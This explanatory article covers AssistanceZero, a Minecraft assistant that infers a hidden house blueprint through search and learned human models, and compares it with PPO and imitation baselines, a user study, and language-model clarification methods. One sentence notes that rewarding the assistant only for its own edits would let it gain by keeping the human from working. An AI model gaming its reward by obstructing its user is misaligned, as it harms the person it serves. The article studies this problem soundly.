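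$$\sum_k \hat p_\ell(k\mid h)\,\big[d_\ell(s_\ell,k)-d_\ell(s'_\ell,k)\big]$$

Here $k$ runs over the ten block types, $h$ is the history of the game so far, and $d_\ell$ is the number of edits needed at that location. The sum has ten terms instead of $10^{400}$. If the network gives a probability of 0.8 that a block of earth should be removed and 0.2 that it should stay, breaking it is worth $0.8-0.2=0.6$.

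Predictions made separately for each block can't show how the blocks depend on each other. If the walls are either all stone or all wood, with equal probability, the network gives each wall block a 50 percent chance of being stone. It would predict the same for a builder who tossed a coin for every block. But the network makes new predictions after every action, using the whole history. Once the human places one stone block, a well-trained network can predict stone for the rest of the walls.

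### Why doing nothing looks safe

Like Fern and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a human model, which left an ordinary POMDP for the assistant to solve. They tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method in which the assistant plays many games and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward than expected.

PPO easily learned to build a house that it could see, but built essentially none of the house when it was hidden. Most of the assistant's edits are wrong early in training, so the clearest pattern in the rewards is that editing scores worse than doing nothing. Editing is worthwhile only once the assistant can predict the house, and PPO has to learn to predict and to act at the same time from the same noisy rewards. These rewards also depend on what the human does, and even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point.

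To improve the assistant, the researchers removed the network's memory, rewarded the assistant only for its own edits, and added a training signal for choosing the right type of block. Together these changes raised the assistant's share of the house to 7.2 percent. However, rewarding the assistant only for its own edits changes the game, because it could then gain by keeping the human from working. The researchers also trained the PPO network to predict the house, but the assistant's share fell to 2.8 percent. PPO doesn't use such predictions to plan, which may be why they didn't help.

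### Four outputs and a search

The researchers' algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the house and uses its predictions to plan. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a tree search. AlphaZero can search ahead because it is given the rules of the game, including how to determine the winner. The Minecraft assistant isn't given the reward for an edit or the human's next action, so its network has to predict both.

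| Output of the network | What it estimates | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | how promising each assistant action is | the actions that the search tried most |
| Value | the total reward still to come | the reward that followed in practice games |
| Goal | the type of block at each location in the finished house | the true house, which the simulator knows |
| Next human action | how likely each human action is | what the simulated human did next |

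The search imagines one possible future at a time. At each point it picks the assistant action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a)+c\,\pi(a\mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a)}$$

where $Q$ is the average result of that action so far, $\pi$ is the policy output, $N$ counts how often the search has tried each action, and $c$ sets how much it explores. The second term favours promising actions that the search has rarely tried. Next, the search draws a human action from the network's predictions, works out the new state and estimates the reward from the predicted house. When it reaches a situation it has not seen before, it uses the network's value estimate for the rest of the game and updates the averages along the way. It repeats this 100 times per decision in training and 20 times in the tests, which is about as many as an older graphics card could manage in real time.

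The search adds each human action it simulates to the history, and the network then predicts the house again. The search can therefore account for what the human's next move will reveal about the house. It estimates the human's part of the reward with the new predictions and the assistant's part with the old ones, because only the human's action contains information about the house. This keeps the assistant from treating its own actions as clues, a mistake the information-gathering robot in the thirty-recipe kitchen may have made.

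The researchers tested the assistants on 1,000 games with unfamiliar houses and a simulated human that imitates people.

| Assistant | House completed | Human edits | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with the best remedies | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

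With AssistanceZero, the pair completed more of the house and the human made 21 percent fewer edits. Turning off the search during the test made no difference, so the benefit of the search comes from training, when the policy learns to imitate the search's choices. The comparison with PPO isn't quite even, because the reported settings give AssistanceZero about 8.2 million steps of practice and PPO about 4.9 million.

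Memory was essential. Without it, AssistanceZero's share of the house was slightly below zero, meaning it did slightly more harm than good. The network also tended to predict whichever houses it had encountered most recently. Laidlaw and colleagues countered this by penalizing predictions that moved too far from its earlier ones. In a smaller test, the assistant built 25 percent of the house with the penalty and 18 percent without it.

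### Which human to practise with

All this training depends on the human model. To collect data, the researchers recorded 18 games in which five people built houses from a transparent blueprint. In half the games, an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The two could watch each other but had no other way to communicate.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models of three kinds. Two models learned only to maximise reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three learned to imitate the recorded players. The other three used piKL, which starts from an imitation model's probabilities and runs a tree search for actions that earn more reward. The table shows both reward-maximising models and the imitation and piKL models that learned from all 18 games. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to what a person did, so lower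 is better.

| Human model | Cross-entropy, people building alone | Built after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-maximising (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

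With natural logarithms, a cross-entropy of 1.98 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent for the action the person took, which is high given how many actions are possible. The PPO model's 12.23 corresponds to about one in 200,000. Guessing at random among 20,000 actions would score 9.9, so the PPO model predicts people worse than chance. It was trained to choose somewhat randomly, as a Boltzmann human does, but it evidently makes different mistakes from people.

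The imitation model predicts single actions best but builds too slowly, probably because small errors add up and lead it into situations the recorded players never faced. Adding the search makes it slightly worse at predicting people but brings its speed close to theirs. This match is partly by design, because the researchers tuned how far the search could depart from imitation. The model built 60 percent of the house in five minutes when given more freedom and 36 percent when given less.

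They then trained one assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants that had practised with piKL humans did best overall, and those that had practised with reward-maximising humans did worst. This fits what Carroll and colleagues found in Overcooked.

### Predicting a builder is not helping one

The researchers also built two assistants that learn by imitation. The first resembles code-completion programs. It learned from 10,000 games played by the imitation model to predict a builder's next action without seeing the blueprint, and it mostly acts when it is confident. The second, the fine-tuned assistant, started from the first and learned to copy the experienced player who helped in the recorded games.

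The piKL human needed 245 edits alone, 240 and 241 with these assistants, and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built 26 percent of the house. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings for the fine-tuned assistant, but it had only nine games of expert help to copy, and more demonstrations might have narrowed the gap. They did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual next step in training chatbots, which relies on people's judgements of the assistant's behaviour. They thought people would find it hard to judge single actions in this game, such as whether a step to the left was better than a step up.

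### Sixteen builders

Sixteen people then played with the assistants. Each had a different house and built it five times, first for practice and then in four conditions in a balanced order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the fine-tuned assistant, and with an expert human player. None of the assistants, including the expert, had seen the house before, and participants didn't know which assistant they were playing with.

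| Assistant | Helpfulness out of 5 (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

With AssistanceZero, people needed significantly fewer edits than they did alone ($p<0.05$ in a one-sided test). The expert was still clearly more helpful.

AssistanceZero's responses to corrections impressed participants. Laidlaw and colleagues describe one game in which it had built the stone walls one block too high. The person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then helped break the others. In another game, someone started a roof, and the assistant continued it while they worked elsewhere.

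The network learned these responses in training, without anyone programming them. It saw many houses and many simulated people fixing mistakes, so it could learn that if one block at the top of a wall is unwanted, its neighbours may be too. The person doesn't have to be trying to teach the assistant. Someone ignoring it would break the same block, because that block has to be removed anyway. The most informative move is also an efficient one, as with tomatoes for soup.

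The study is small. Its participants copied a blueprint, so they knew exactly what they wanted and had no reason to change their minds, unlike someone designing a house as they build it.

### What a fixed human leaves out

AssistanceZero looks for the best response to one human model, not the best pair of policies, so it can't discover a code that would help both partners if the human learned it too. The search in the piKL model even assumes that the assistant will do nothing, so this simulated human would never break one block as a hint and leave the rest unless the imitation part had learned something similar from the recorded players. The assistant can understand a signal only to the extent that it appears in the human data, which come from five people.

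The researchers' formal model also assumes that the human's action depends only on the current state and the house. They cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for this, but in that result the action can also depend on the robot's belief. In practice, the imitation models have a memory of the game, which predicted people's actions better than the current state alone. If the recorded players responded to what the assistant seemed to have understood, these models could too.

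In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' algorithms, both partners learn. The human changes policy only occasionally, which gives the assistant time to adapt. The pair's average reward per round falls short of 63 percent of the best pair's reward by an amount that shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ rounds, so halving the shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. But the human has to follow a prescribed algorithm, and the computing time grows with the number of possible preferences, so the method could not run with $10^{400}$ possible houses.

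### From blocks to sentences

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using the same approach to train language models. Messages would replace edits, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. A language model would play the user, perhaps after training on real conversations, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Because the reward would depend on the whole conversation, the assistant would have a reason to ask when a request was unclear. For a coding assistant, the goal could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user, so the assistant would be rewarded for fixing bugs the user hadn't noticed.

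The choice of human model matters here too. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results on writing tasks. People preferred the assistant that practised with a model told to play a user over the untrained version 51 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. When the assistant practised with a simulator trained on real users' messages, they preferred it 58 percent of the time. Using a larger simulator helped only when it was trained on real messages. Role-playing models tend to be too cooperative and orderly, whereas real people rephrase things confusingly and leave out steps. On an automated benchmark, even the assistant that practised with a role-playing model improved slightly. *Training User Simulators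 with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports improvements with prompted and trained simulators, but Suh and colleagues' study shows that such gains may not carry over to people.

Goals are harder to represent in language than in Minecraft, because a sentence has no fixed grid of locations to predict. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps a short list of possible goals in plain words and updates it during the conversation. For example, someone shopping for cake ingredients might first want a vanilla cake for twelve and later add that it must contain no dairy. A language model proposes goals, compares them in pairs and drops the unlikely ones. On 30 multiple-choice questions, this ranking always chose the right answer when it was on the list, while simpler prompts chose it 56 to 63 percent of the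 time. When the model had to propose the answers itself, accuracy fell to 33 percent, about the same as for the other methods, because ranking can't help if the right answer is never proposed.

*MindZero* (2026) describes the same difficulty for a helper that watches someone assemble coloured blocks and has to come up with possible goals at every step. The helper has to decide on a goal soon enough to be of much use, but deciding too early may lead it to work towards the wrong one.

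In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) treat conversation as an assistance game with a fixed user model, and note that solvers such as AssistanceZero can't handle goals in natural language. Their assistant also keeps a short weighted list of possible goals. It estimates how much an answer would improve its next actions, and asks only if the improvement justifies the trouble of asking. The robot that asked about red or white sauce instead decided whether to ask mainly by how uncertain it was.

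Whether an assistant should ask or act can depend on whether the user can correct its mistakes, as an invented example shows. A request has two equally likely meanings. The right action is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question first subtracts 0.1. If the first action is final, acting at once is worth 0.5 and asking is worth 0.9, so the assistant should ask. If the user can correct a wrong action, and the correction also subtracts 0.1, acting at once is worth $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.9=0.95$, so the assistant should act without asking. The Minecraft assistant's wall was a mistake of this kind, which the user could correct with little effort.

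In a simulated household where users had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, the new assistant satisfied 56 to 59 percent of them when it could learn from examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, letting users make corrections reduced the total number of questions and corrections only for the new assistant. Language models simulated the users in these tests, and the assistant looked only one step ahead.

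*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* uses neither a list of goals nor a simulated user. Its coding assistant learns from existing programs, using a language model's predictions to decide where each suggestion should stop. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a standard assistant 78 percent of the time, and it made 38 percent fewer suggestions. But it doesn't learn what a particular programmer wants, so it can't apply one correction to the rest of the work, as the Minecraft assistant did with the wall after one block was broken.
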